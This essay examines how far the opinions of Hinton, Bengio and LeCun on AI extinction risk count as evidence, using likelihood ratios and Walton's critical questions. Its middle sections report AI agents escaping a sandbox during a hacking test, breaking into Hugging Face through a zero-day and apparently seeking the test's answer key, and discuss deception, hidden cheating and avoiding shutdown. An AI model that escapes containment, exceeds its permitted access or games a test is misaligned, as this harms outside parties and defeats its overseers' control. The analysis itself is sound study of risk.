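# Disagreement among the most eminent AI researchers and the weight of scientific authority

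## Who disagrees about extinction from AI, and the terms of the question

Computer scientists, including three of the most decorated in the field, disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause the death of every human being. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called computing's Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning, the technique underlying today's AI systems. Hinton and Bengio treat human extinction as a serious possibility, while LeCun does not worry about it. Newspapers call all three "godfathers of AI", so people on either side of an argument about AI policy can cite an eminent researcher who agrees with them.

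Most readers cannot check the technical arguments themselves, so they have to decide how much the researchers' opinions are worth as evidence and when citing one of them misleads. A panel that writes a scientific report for governments also has to decide how to handle these opinions. The answers depend on what the researchers actually said, which is more complicated than the headlines suggest.

### What the three laureates said in 2026

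Hinton's most quoted estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI, 10%, was a response to someone else's figure. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), agreed with him and put the chance above 10% within ten years, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). On 9 September the BBC programme Newsnight asked Hinton whether he agreed. He replied that nobody knows how to estimate such a thing but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). He also said it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, according to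 NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*.

The presenter offered Hinton a figure and he declined to call it unreasonable, which is weaker than predicting a 10% chance of extinction. His answer rules out 1% but allows for estimates well above or below 10%. Within days, retellings made his claim stronger. The summary line of 董's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, gives Hinton's estimate as above 10%. Another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), credits the original estimate to Coxon instead of Hubinger.

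According to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, Hinton told the Guardian in October that he was not predicting anything. He explained that he gives a number to convey that the risk is serious, since nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. His November warnings concern a much nearer and smaller danger than extinction. Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, reported that he expects a large incident this year or next, such as a temporary blackout of financial or power systems. By 20 November, the headline of Kennedy (2026), *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, used a nuclear comparison. Hinton does not consider himself a doomer, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, a Romanian report on the Guardian's November interview.

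Bengio's position is harder to state precisely because he gives no estimate with his warnings. He spoke to the news agency AFP on 15 September, and The Straits Times ran the story as *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. In the sentence that AFP quotes, Bengio attributes the words "we're losing control" to the companies and adds that people like him had long expected this. He then described a longer-term situation in which AI no longer needs people to do things in the physical world. He twice called the destruction of humanity an extreme of that situation, and said that even the shutdown of a banking system would be very serious. In November he said that humanity is "racing towards huge dangers", a phrase CBS News used in the title of *We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026).

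A third Bengio warning circulates with a date of May 2026 but dates from autumn 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, is a new version of a Fortune story from 1 October 2025, with quotations from that autumn. The headline puts extinction within ten years, but in the text Bengio's window of five to ten years applies to "major risks from AI models", a much wider category. Bengio also says in the article that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. That is a view about how much risk a society should tolerate, so it isn't comparable to Hinton's 10%, which is a guess at the risk itself.

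LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and now at his own company, AMI Labs, gave his position to Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, published by Fortune on 1 October. Here too the headline and the article differ. LeCun did tell Forlini that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, but his "zero concerns" were about the run of incidents in which AI agents (programs that take actions on their own) had broken out of their limits. The best known of these is the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. LeCun blames badly built sandboxes, which are sealed environments for testing software, and calls the incidents "totally preventable". Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, distinguishes the two statements.

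The mix-up is only slightly unfair to LeCun, since "not at all" is about as flat as "zero", but he didn't give a probability. Someone who isn't worried at all might think extinction is impossible, or might think it is possible but very easy to prevent, and those beliefs have different consequences for policy. LeCun's confidence is no easier to check than Hinton's number, which Hinton himself says is imprecise.

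### What the Turing Award honours

The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society of computer scientists, gives the Turing Award each year for contributions of lasting importance to computing. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun received it in 2019 for breakthroughs in artificial neural networks (O'Brien, 2023, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*). These networks are made of many simple connected units and learn from examples, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote. Hinton also won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning.

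A prize of this kind recognizes past work. The judges looked back over decades, after the methods had succeeded, and decided who deserved the credit. They did not ask the winners for forecasts or compare the winners' forecasts with what happened later. The award is therefore very good evidence that LeCun, Hinton and Bengio know how neural networks learn, but it gives no direct evidence about which of them is right on extinction, since all three won it.

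### Other prominent researchers

Three people are also a small part of the field, and even of the living laureates. Some of the others have taken positions that don't fit well into either camp, and several of the statements are old enough that the people who made them may have changed their views.

- Andrew Yao (Turing Award 2000) and Stuart Russell, 2024. Russell has no Turing Award but co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Both joined Hinton and Bengio as authors of an article in *Science* that listed human extinction among the possible results of unchecked AI development.
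- Andrew Barto (Turing Award 2024, for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward), March 2025. He criticised companies for releasing AI software to millions of people without safeguards. That is a complaint about engineering practice and commits him to nothing on extinction.
- Richard Sutton (co-winner with Barto), September 2025. He argued in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel that digital intelligence or augmented humans will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now, and he urged people to see this in a positive light. He shares with Hinton the expectation that AI may take over and shares with LeCun the lack of alarm.
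- Judea Pearl (Turing Award 2011, for work on probability and causation). His view on the odds of extinction is unclear, and the prize is no reason to enter him on either side.
- Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI programme, September 2026. CBS interviewed him on whether to take the recent declarations of a threat to humanity seriously, in a broadcast that also featured Hinton, CBS News' *AI risks* (2026). The line that people usually quote from Ng, comparing fear of killer robots to worry about overpopulation on Mars, dates from 2015. It is poor evidence of what he thinks about the systems of 2026.
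- Aidan Gomez, a co-author of the 2017 paper behind most current language models and now head of the AI company Cohere, May 2023 and September 2026. In 2023 he told O'Brien that talk of an "extinction-level event" was unproductive. In 2026, according to 董, he called the newest models the most powerful cyberweapons ever created, while blaming the summer's break-outs on weak containment. He can hold both views without contradiction.

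Margaret Mitchell, who once helped lead Google's AI ethics team, should not be listed among those with high or low estimates of the risk, because she objected to the choice of subject. She told O'Brien in May 2023 that Hinton was skipping over discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography, which harm people now, "to worry about something farther off". Someone could agree with all of this and still put the probability of extinction at 10%, or at zero. Writers who count Mitchell among those who dismiss the risk attribute to her an answer to a question that she declined to put first. She also said this more than three years ago, well before AI agents had attacked anybody.

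### Extinction, catastrophe and loss of control

Part of the apparent disagreement comes from people talking about different outcomes. Extinction risk is the probability that AI causes the death of all humans, and it means little without a time horizon. Catastrophe is a wider category that includes extinction as well as events that kill very many people or wreck their institutions but leave survivors. Bengio gives the destruction of democracies as a less radical example. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it.

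Loss of control and extinction can each happen without the other. AI systems could escape human control and leave humans alive. A person in full control of an AI system could also use it to design a lethal virus that might kill many people. The July attack on Hugging Face shows why the second half of the definition matters. OpenAI's agents did things that nobody had authorised, but if the engineers could readily regain control of them afterwards, the episode does not count as loss of control.

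People often cite figures for these outcomes without separating them. Hinton has given three figures himself. One, reported in NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*, is for catastrophic harm, and he called it more of a gut feeling than a scientific estimate. The same article gives the opposing figure from Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia.

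| Who and when | Outcome | Time horizon | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | ten years | above 10% | International Business Times |
| Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | ten years | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | NDTV |
| Hinton, September 2026 | catastrophic harm | none given | 10–20% | NDTV Profit |
| Hinton, October 2026 | human extinction | coming decades | 10–20% | DoNews |
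| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, undated | civilizational catastrophe | none given | 10–25% | International Business Times |
| Huang, 2026 | AI destroys the world | to 2030 | 0% | NDTV Profit |

Hinton, Hubinger and Amodei give figures for different claims, although International Business Times presents them as "different numbers on the same claim". Amodei's range is for catastrophe, which includes extinction and lesser disasters, so over any given period it must be at least as likely as extinction. Somebody who agrees with Amodei's range could consistently put extinction at 1%, or at 20%.

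Estimates are also hard to compare when they cover different periods. Hinton's 10% over ten years and his 10–20% over several decades are consistent, because a longer period gives a disaster more chances to happen. Huang and Hinton obviously disagree, but how much depends on when the danger falls. If Hinton's 10% were spread evenly over the decade, the risk would be about 1% a year and a little over 4% by the end of 2030, compared with Huang's zero. If all of the danger came after 2030, the two figures would not conflict.

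### Assessments, eminence and balance

A scientific assessment is a report by an appointed group that reviews existing research for governments, without doing new research. The obvious example here is the International AI Safety Report. Its second edition appeared in February 2026, runs to 220 pages, draws on contributions from 100 experts and makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Bengio chairs the report, so one party to the disagreement leads the main attempt to summarise the evidence. He does keep the roles separate, and he gave Transformer his hopes for an international agreement as a researcher, not as chair. People who quote him are often less careful, but what he tells a newspaper is not a finding of the assessment. The 2026 edition concluded that the AI systems then in use were not capable of taking control of humanity, which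 is much less alarming than what Bengio says in interviews. The two can be compatible, because the interviews are mostly about where the technology is heading.

Eminence is standing in a field as shown by prizes, citations and fame, whether or not the person is accurate on the question asked. CBS News calls Bengio the most cited scientist alive, which is a measure of eminence. Expertise means having far more true beliefs than most people about a given question, together with the skill to answer new questions of that kind. A person can therefore have expertise on how to train a neural network and none on how governments respond to emergencies. According to Știrile ProTV, Hinton says in a new documentary that his reputation makes him a spokesman and that he has a duty to use it. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'* (2026) quotes Huang drawing a similar distinction in a complaint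 about Hinton: "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific". Huang is right about that, and the rule applies equally to LeCun's lack of worry and to Huang's own estimate of zero.

False balance means presenting two views as if they had equal support when they do not. A broadcaster who invites one researcher to warn about extinction and another to dismiss the risk may or may not be creating it, depending on how opinion divides among researchers in general. The split among the three laureates doesn't show this, because they are only three people, whom a prize committee picked for closely related work. "Two of the three godfathers are worried" therefore doesn't mean that two-thirds of experts are. A committee honouring a different branch of AI might have picked laureates who divided differently.

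### The likelihood ratio

To ask what an opinion is worth as evidence is to ask how far it should move somebody who hears it. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. With beliefs written as odds, the rule is a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader gives a 10% probability, or odds of 1:9, to a claim that could later be checked, such as that a certain AI agent can break out of its sandbox. A famous researcher then announces that it can. If this researcher would say so in 60% of cases where the claim was true and 30% of cases where it was false (these numbers are invented), the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. The odds double to 2:9, and the probability rises to about 18%.

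The same rule applies when the researcher offers reassurance. If he always says either that the agent can get out or that it cannot, then he says it cannot in 40% of the cases where it can and in 70% of the cases where it can't. The ratio is 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57, so the reader's 10% estimate that it can get out falls to about 6%.

This calculation does not include fame. If the researcher would sound the alarm 60% of the time whether or not the agent could escape, the ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 10%, however many prizes the researcher has won. The ratio is also 1 for a researcher who is equally likely to be reassuring in both cases. For the sandbox claim, one could in principle count how often the researcher's past statements were right. Nobody can do that for Hinton or LeCun on human extinction, so anyone who wants a ratio for their opinions has to estimate it indirectly.

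## The claims on which the leading researchers part

Human extinction is the end of an argument made of smaller claims, and evidence already exists on some of those. The usual argument that AI systems could kill everyone runs roughly like this:

1. Developers build systems smarter than humans, and soon.
2. Those systems pursue goals of their own.
3. Their goals conflict with ours.
4. Safeguards fail to stop them.
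5. The harm is total, meaning that nobody survives.

The probability of the whole argument is the product of the probabilities of the five claims, each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. A researcher who gives them 80%, 60%, 70%, 60% and 50% (all invented figures) ends up at about 10%, which happens to be Hinton's figure. Another who gives the claim about goals 5% and the claim about safeguards 10%, but agrees on the other three claims, ends up at 0.14%, about seventy times lower.

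The list leaves out deliberate misuse, such as a person using AI to design a virus. Hinton attributes most of the risks, and all of the short-term ones, to people misusing AI, according to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*. The danger of misuse would remain even if LeCun were right about everything below.

### Whether smarter systems are coming soon

Hinton has shortened his timeline considerably. He told Newsnight in September 2026 that he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or fewer, according to Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026). Infobae presents these as estimates for the extinction risk, but in 2023 Hinton gave the same 30 to 50 years as his old guess for when AI would become smarter than people, so he probably meant that here too.

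Bengio's argument depends less on AI surpassing people at everything. According to 董, he wrote in a blog post of 11 September that today's systems already have the hacking and persuasion skills to act against human interests and cause serious harm. He added that recent incidents show AI planning over days or weeks, and that the danger grows if its long-term planning keeps improving.

LeCun accepts that machines will eventually surpass people, but he denies that they will do it soon or with current methods. VentureBeat reported that in 2023 he mocked technology leaders for believing that superhuman AI was "just around the corner" and would have all the characteristics of current large language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. He still thinks that making these models bigger will not be enough, according to *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta,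 dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, on the French site Developpez.com. De Agostini (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* that LeCun's company builds world models, which learn to predict how a physical environment changes, and that he expects them to overtake language models.

This disagreement is factual, and the evidence of the past three years fits Hinton's view better than LeCun's. LeCun has long argued that language models cannot really plan, and agents that carry out an attack in thousands of steps are at least awkward for that view. They don't refute it, because hacking happens in text and code, where language models are at their best, and LeCun's doubts are mostly about the physical world.

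### Where an AI system would get goals of its own

An agent that carries out a long task has to split it into subgoals. Hinton argues that more control helps with almost any task, so a capable agent will tend to seek control even if nobody asked it to. In 2023 he warned of trouble if these systems came to care about getting ever more control, according to Știrile ProTV. Such an agent could come into conflict with people without any malice, because they are in its way. Hinton told Channel 4 News in November 2026 that a superintelligent AI which saw humans as an obstacle to its goals could easily get rid of them, according to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg.

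LeCun thinks this sort of worry confuses intelligence with a drive to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American essay, that animals got their urge to survive and dominate from evolution, which AI systems never went through. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligent things want power for its own sake, but it doesn't really address Hinton's argument that a system with no urges could still seek control as a means to something else.

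LeCun's other answer, that designers choose the objectives, does address the point. In the architecture he proposed in 2022, a system plans by searching for actions that satisfy an objective set by people, subject to guardrails that its learning cannot alter. If that works, the system's goals will never come to conflict with human ones, however intelligent it becomes.

Hinton's position ends up close to LeCun's. In a Financial Times interview summarised in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Tεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2025), he said that the only case he knows of a much less intelligent being controlling a much more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. He had said in an earlier radio interview, covered by Root.cz's *Geoffrey Hinton říká, že s pravděpodobností 10-20 % lidstvo vymře*, that even this case was hard for evolution to produce. The example is only an analogy, but it shows that such control is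 possible. Hinton concludes that people must design AI so that "it won't want to" get rid of them, as NDTV quotes him. LeCun wrote on LinkedIn in August 2025 that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of what he himself had argued for years. They disagree about how hard this is to do. LeCun regards it as an engineering problem, while Hinton says that nobody has yet worked out how to do it.

Bengio would rather not give AI goals. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would build explanations of the world from data and answer questions with probabilities. It would take no actions, and its developers would not train it to pursue any outcome. It could also check AI agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build it.

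If Bengio's design works, the argument that AI could cause human extinction fails at the claim about goals. But companies want to sell agents, and anyone can turn a system that answers questions into an agent by having software act on its answers. Still, his proposal shows how far he is from LeCun, who wants machines that pursue objectives inside guardrails. Bengio thinks that pursuing objectives is itself the source of the danger.

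### Whether safeguards would fail, and how badly

All three laureates have a low opinion of current safeguards. LeCun told Forlini that many AI companies lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. Hinton thinks the companies put too little effort into learning how people could live safely with superintelligent systems. Bengio complains more specifically that attempts to fix misbehaviour may only hide it. If a developer penalises all the cheating it catches, training also favours cheating it can't catch. He wants more research on monitoring what AI systems do, the reasoning they write out and the activity inside their neural networks.

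LeCun's optimism has a weak spot here. In a 2019 public exchange on Facebook with Stuart Russell and others, he said that the danger would exist only if people clever enough to build superintelligent machines were also stupid enough to give them bad objectives and no safeguards. In 2026 he describes the leading companies in roughly those terms. He could reply that today's agents are nowhere near superintelligent and that engineers learn from their failures. That may well be true, but then his lack of worry depends on predicting how companies will behave as well as how machines work.

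Researchers give the least argument for the claim that the harm would be total. Hinton mentions engineered viruses, devastating cyberattacks, access to nuclear weapons and an AI that causes chaos "just by talking to people". Each of these could kill a great many people, but that is far short of killing everyone, and his argument for the larger claim is mostly that there are countless other ways. His reasoning resembles that of a beginner about to play a chess grandmaster, who can't name the winning move but expects to lose. This is reasonable if the system is far smarter than people and is working against them, but it adds nothing for someone who, like LeCun, rejects those claims.

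### Rival readings of the Hugging Face attack

Both camps have commented in detail on only one event, the attack of July 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI was testing unreleased models on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, with some of their usual guardrails off. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they hacked out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face through a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the defenders. Hugging Face reported the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed five days later that its models were responsible.

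According to early accounts, the agents were looking for the test's answer key. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its August investigation that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scoring worked.

LeCun thinks that the sandboxes leaked and that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Surrey, also denied that the agent had gone rogue. He said in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that it was given a task and cheated to do it.

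Bengio called the attack "deeply concerning" and said that agents are willing to cheat and deceive to pursue misaligned and unintended goals (quoted in The Indian Express, *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*). He said controlled tests had shown the same behaviour for months, and he expects more such attacks if development continues on its present path.

These readings are partly about different claims. LeCun's remark about sandboxes concerns safeguards, and he is obviously right that the safeguards failed. He also says that the agents did as they were told, which is a claim about their goals, and Bengio contradicts it. Even on goals they disagree less than it seems, because both describe what researchers call reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) defines this as pursuing an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores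 highly but isn't the intended behaviour. The agents were working on OpenAI's task, but in a way that OpenAI didn't want.

Astral Codex Ten argues that it isn't reassuring that the system was doing what it was told, since people who worry about misalignment always expected it to look like this. In their best-known thought experiment, an AI ordered to make as many paperclips as possible obeys by turning the whole world into paperclips. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, stresses that the system formed no high-level goal or motive of its own, but he still thinks the attack should be a wake-up call.

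OpenAI first understood the attack mainly as a security issue but later concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", according to its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. This conclusion supports Bengio on the agents' behaviour, and it comes from the people who have the logs. But OpenAI's August report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), also has a section on gaps in the company's safeguards for internal tests, which gives LeCun some support.

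Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objects to blaming the agent at all. In her reply to Bengio, she wrote that a system's deceptive behaviour is evidence about the developer's testing and containment, not about any will in the software. She also pointed out that a problem in the agent calls for technical alignment research, while a problem in the company calls for liability and compulsory testing. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, goes further and rejects even the words "cheating" and "hacking", arguing that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents. Rejecting those words seems too strong for a break-in through an unknown flaw.

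Hinton compared the attack to the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, as a warning of something worse. The comparison is about safeguards, and it fits poorly with his other arguments. A reactor has no goals, and the usual lesson of Three Mile Island is that the design was bad and the operators were poorly prepared, which is roughly what LeCun says about OpenAI.

The attack is weaker evidence about the agents' goals than either side suggests. A break-in during a hacking test with the guardrails off is likely if the agents merely follow instructions and the sandbox leaks, but it is also likely if training has taught them to pursue success by any means. The likelihood ratio between the two views is therefore not far from 1. An escape from a well-built sandbox during a task unrelated to hacking would be much better evidence, because it is improbable on LeCun's view but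 not on Bengio's.

### Disagreements that are not about the facts

Some of the disagreement would disappear if the researchers attached dates to their statements. Hinton's 10% covers the next ten years, but LeCun doesn't say what period his lack of worry covers. If he means the next decade, and thinks language models are a dead end, he could agree with Hinton about the 2050s without their interviews showing it.

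They also have different systems in mind. Hinton means future systems well beyond today's tools. When LeCun calls AI limited, he means current language models, and when he calls it controllable, he means systems designed around built-in objectives, which nobody has yet made at anything near human level. Neither statement contradicts Hinton's fear of what a much-improved language-model agent might do. Finding a real contradiction would require asking both men about the same system, such as an agent trained by today's methods that can work unsupervised for a year.

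Then there is the burden of proof. Hinton wants AI companies to give an independent authority good statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm before they release it, as drug companies must. He cites thalidomide, a drug of the 1950s that caused severe birth defects, to show what happens when the testing comes afterwards. LeCun has compared regulating superhuman AI now to regulating near-supersonic flights across the Atlantic in 1925. He worries more about regulatory capture, in which dominant companies shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals, than about extinction. Two people who both put the risk at 1% could disagree about all of this, so a researcher's view on regulation is a poor guide to his estimate of the danger. (LeCun's charge that many people in AI safety have an agenda is a different matter again.)

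### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

One study tried to find out which of these differences matter. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament in which specialists and generalist forecasters disagreed widely about AI risk. According to its full report, the institute followed this up in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out what would change their minds.

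The study had 22 participants. The concerned group were all specialists, and the sceptical group were mainly superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting shorter-term events. Each participant spent dozens of hours reading, discussing and forecasting. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, a category that includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in March 2024 and summarised them in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. A peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), followed.

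| Group (median forecast) | Catastrophe by 2100, at the start | Catastrophe by 2100, at the end | Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | about 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Sceptical | about 0.1% | 0.12% | 30% |

Two months of argument barely changed anyone's beliefs. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that the groups can't be disagreeing for lack of information or exposure to the other side, because then the project would have changed their beliefs more. If he is right, Hinton and LeCun's failure to persuade each other in public is weak evidence about which of them has the better arguments.

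The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their forecasts most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between the groups, roughly twenty percentage points, by only about one point. Most of the disagreement was about the longer term. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that people would have time to respond, while the concerned group gave less weight to that kind of precedent. The last column of the table fits this explanation, since the groups' forecasts are close over a thousand years. The comparison is imperfect, however, because "severe harm" in that column also covers a major fall in population or very low well-being.

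The participants made their forecasts within weeks of the release of GPT-4, before companies were selling agents that could work for days, so their numbers shouldn't be treated as anyone's views in 2026. On the crux about dangerous abilities, a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary complained that one version of the criteria was far harder to meet than the others and would take a human team of engineers. That version required a decentralised AI system that could infiltrate secured private computing clusters. OpenAI's agents have since managed a good part of that. The attack doesn't settle the crux, though, because breaking into a company is not the same as surviving there after somebody tries to switch the system off.

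The longer-term disagreement has hardly changed, because no event before 2030 can show how slowly the world will change by 2100. A similar divide has since appeared in Severin Field's 2025 survey of AI experts, in which one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and another saw it as an uncontrollable agent.

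## The argument from expert opinion and its six critical questions

People who cite Hinton or LeCun on extinction are usually making an argument from expert opinion, the inference from "an expert in this field says so" to "it is plausibly true". Logic textbooks traditionally classed it as a fallacy, the appeal to authority. The philosopher Douglas Walton thought this was too harsh. In *On a Razor's Edge* (2014), he treats it as a reasonable argument that further facts can defeat, because people have to rely on experts but can go badly wrong by doing so.

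His original version, from 1989, has three premises and a conclusion. E stands for the expert and A for the claim.

1. E is an expert in a certain domain.
2. E asserts that A is known to be true.
3. A lies within that domain.
4. So A is plausibly true.

"Plausibly" means that the conclusion holds for now. New information can overturn it even if all three premises remain true. In a later version, the expert only has to assert that A is true, not that A is known to be true.

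Walton attached six critical questions to the scheme, and an argument from expert opinion has to survive them before it carries weight:

- Expertise: how credible is E as an expert?
- Field: is E an expert in the field that A belongs to?
- Opinion: what did E actually assert, and does it imply A?
- Trustworthiness: is E personally reliable?
- Consistency: does A fit with what other experts say?
- Backup evidence: does E have evidence for the assertion?

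He arrived at the list by studying bad appeals to experts and by teaching students how to respond to them. He warns that experts benefit from a halo effect and that anyone who questions a famous one can look presumptuous, which a clever arguer can exploit.

### Rebutting, undercutting and the burden of proof

A critic can rebut an argument by giving a reason to think its conclusion is false, or undercut it by giving a reason to think its premises don't support the conclusion. Walton takes this distinction from the philosopher John Pollock, who gives the example of an object that looks red. Its appearance is normally a good reason to believe that it is red. Someone who learns that a red light is shining on the object loses that reason, but the object may still be red.

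In arguments about AI, people often treat an undercutter as if it were a rebuttal. If Hinton's 10% is only a guess, it gives little support to the claim that the risk is high, but that doesn't show the risk is low. If LeCun's stake in his own company biases him, his reassurance loses weight, but his bias isn't evidence that AI is dangerous.

Walton also had to decide how much a critic must do to defeat an argument. If asking a question is enough, the critic can go on asking forever. If the critic always needs evidence, experts can get away with claims they can't support. Walton and Thomas Gordon's solution, which they built into a computer program called the Carneades Argumentation System, was to require evidence from the critic for some questions but not others.

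Asking for backup evidence shifts the burden of proof at once. People expect experts to have evidence, so whoever cites the expert must produce some, or the argument fails. The trustworthiness and consistency questions have no effect until the critic backs them up, for instance by showing that the expert has lied before or by finding another expert who disagrees. Until then, the person citing the expert can reply that of course the expert is reliable. The expertise, field and opinion questions correspond to the premises, which the audience must accept before the argument can start.

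This seems fair, because an accusation of dishonesty is easy to make and hard to disprove, while an expert who has evidence can point to it.

### Hinton's 10% and LeCun's reassurance

Two common arguments about extinction come out of the six questions as follows.

| Question | "Hinton says 10% is not unreasonable, so the risk is substantial" | "LeCun says there is nothing to fear, so the risk is negligible" |
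|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Turing Award and Nobel Prize | Turing Award |
| Field | an expert on how neural networks learn, which may not extend to extinction | the same |
| Opinion | accepted someone else's figure as not unreasonable | said he was not worried at all, with no probability or time horizon |
| Trustworthiness | has taken on the role of public spokesman | runs a company developing a rival to language models |
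| Consistency | LeCun disagrees | Hinton and Bengio disagree |
| Backup evidence | reasons why capable agents would seek control, but no method behind the figure | a proposal for controllable AI, which nobody has built at anything near human level |

The expertise and field questions have nearly the same answers for both men. The consistency question weakens both arguments, because each man is an expert who disagrees with the other. Walton calls this a battle of the experts. In the Carneades model of argument, two equally strong arguments for opposite conclusions leave the claim undecided.

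New evidence can break such a tie. Walton's main example is a statue that the Getty Museum bought as an ancient Greek work in 1985 for $7 million. The geologist Stanley Margolis said that a chemical change in its surface could only have happened over many centuries, so no forger could have produced the change. In the 1990s the marine chemist Miriam Kastner produced the same change in a laboratory. Her result didn't prove the statue was a forgery, but it removed a reason for thinking it genuine. Nobody can run a comparable experiment to test whether AI would cause human extinction.

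The other way to break a tie is to set a standard of proof. Under the weakest useful standard, an argument wins if it is stronger by any margin. Stricter standards require a clear margin, and the user has to decide how wide it should be. A slight advantage for Hinton's side might be enough for someone to fund safety research, but it would be reasonable to want more before halting all AI development. A government should also want more before scrapping its safeguards because LeCun isn't worried.

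The argument from Hinton is weakest on the opinion question. His answer leaves room for estimates well above or below 10%, so it doesn't imply that the risk is 10%, or even probably close to that. The argument doesn't satisfy the premise in Walton's 1989 version, because Hinton said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. It doesn't satisfy the later version either, because he never asserted that the figure was true.

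*Two Types of Arguments from Position to Know* states that citing an expert cannot justify a firmer attitude than the expert's own. Someone who writes that "Hinton puts the risk at 10%" and builds a policy on the number is treating the estimate as firmer than Hinton does.

Hinton's remark that it would be "very foolish" to assume 1% is a better premise because it is an assertion. The argument then becomes "Hinton says it is foolish to assume 1%, so the risk may well be higher". This is more modest, but it follows from what he said. Whether a risk somewhat above 1% is substantial depends on how much risk people should tolerate, and a computer scientist has no special authority on that.

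LeCun's statement that he isn't worried "at all" satisfies the rule about firmness. But it describes his own state of mind, so it doesn't imply that the risk is negligible unless he would worry about any risk that wasn't negligible.

The argument from LeCun's opinion is weakest on the question of backup evidence. The risk is negligible only if every route to disaster is very unlikely, because one plausible route is enough to make it substantial. LeCun's proposal for built-in objectives, even if it works, does not cover language-model agents or deliberate misuse.

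Hinton doesn't do well on this question either if the claim is the 10% figure itself. Walton asks only whether the expert has evidence, and both men have some, but a reader needs to know how good it is.

### Goldman's novice and the two experts

Someone who has applied Walton's questions to both arguments may still not know whom to believe. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can reasonably trust one of two rival experts more than the other without becoming an expert himself. The novice has no opinions about the subject that he trusts enough to use. Goldman compares him to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

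Goldman calls someone an expert in the strong sense if they have far more true beliefs about a field than most people do, which excludes anyone who is largely wrong about its main questions. He also allows a weaker sense, which covers anyone who knows the evidence and the main opinions about it very well. Hinton and LeCun could both be experts on extinction in the weaker sense, but they can't both be experts in the strong sense if their views really contradict each other.

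Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals and credentials, the experts' interests, and their track records.

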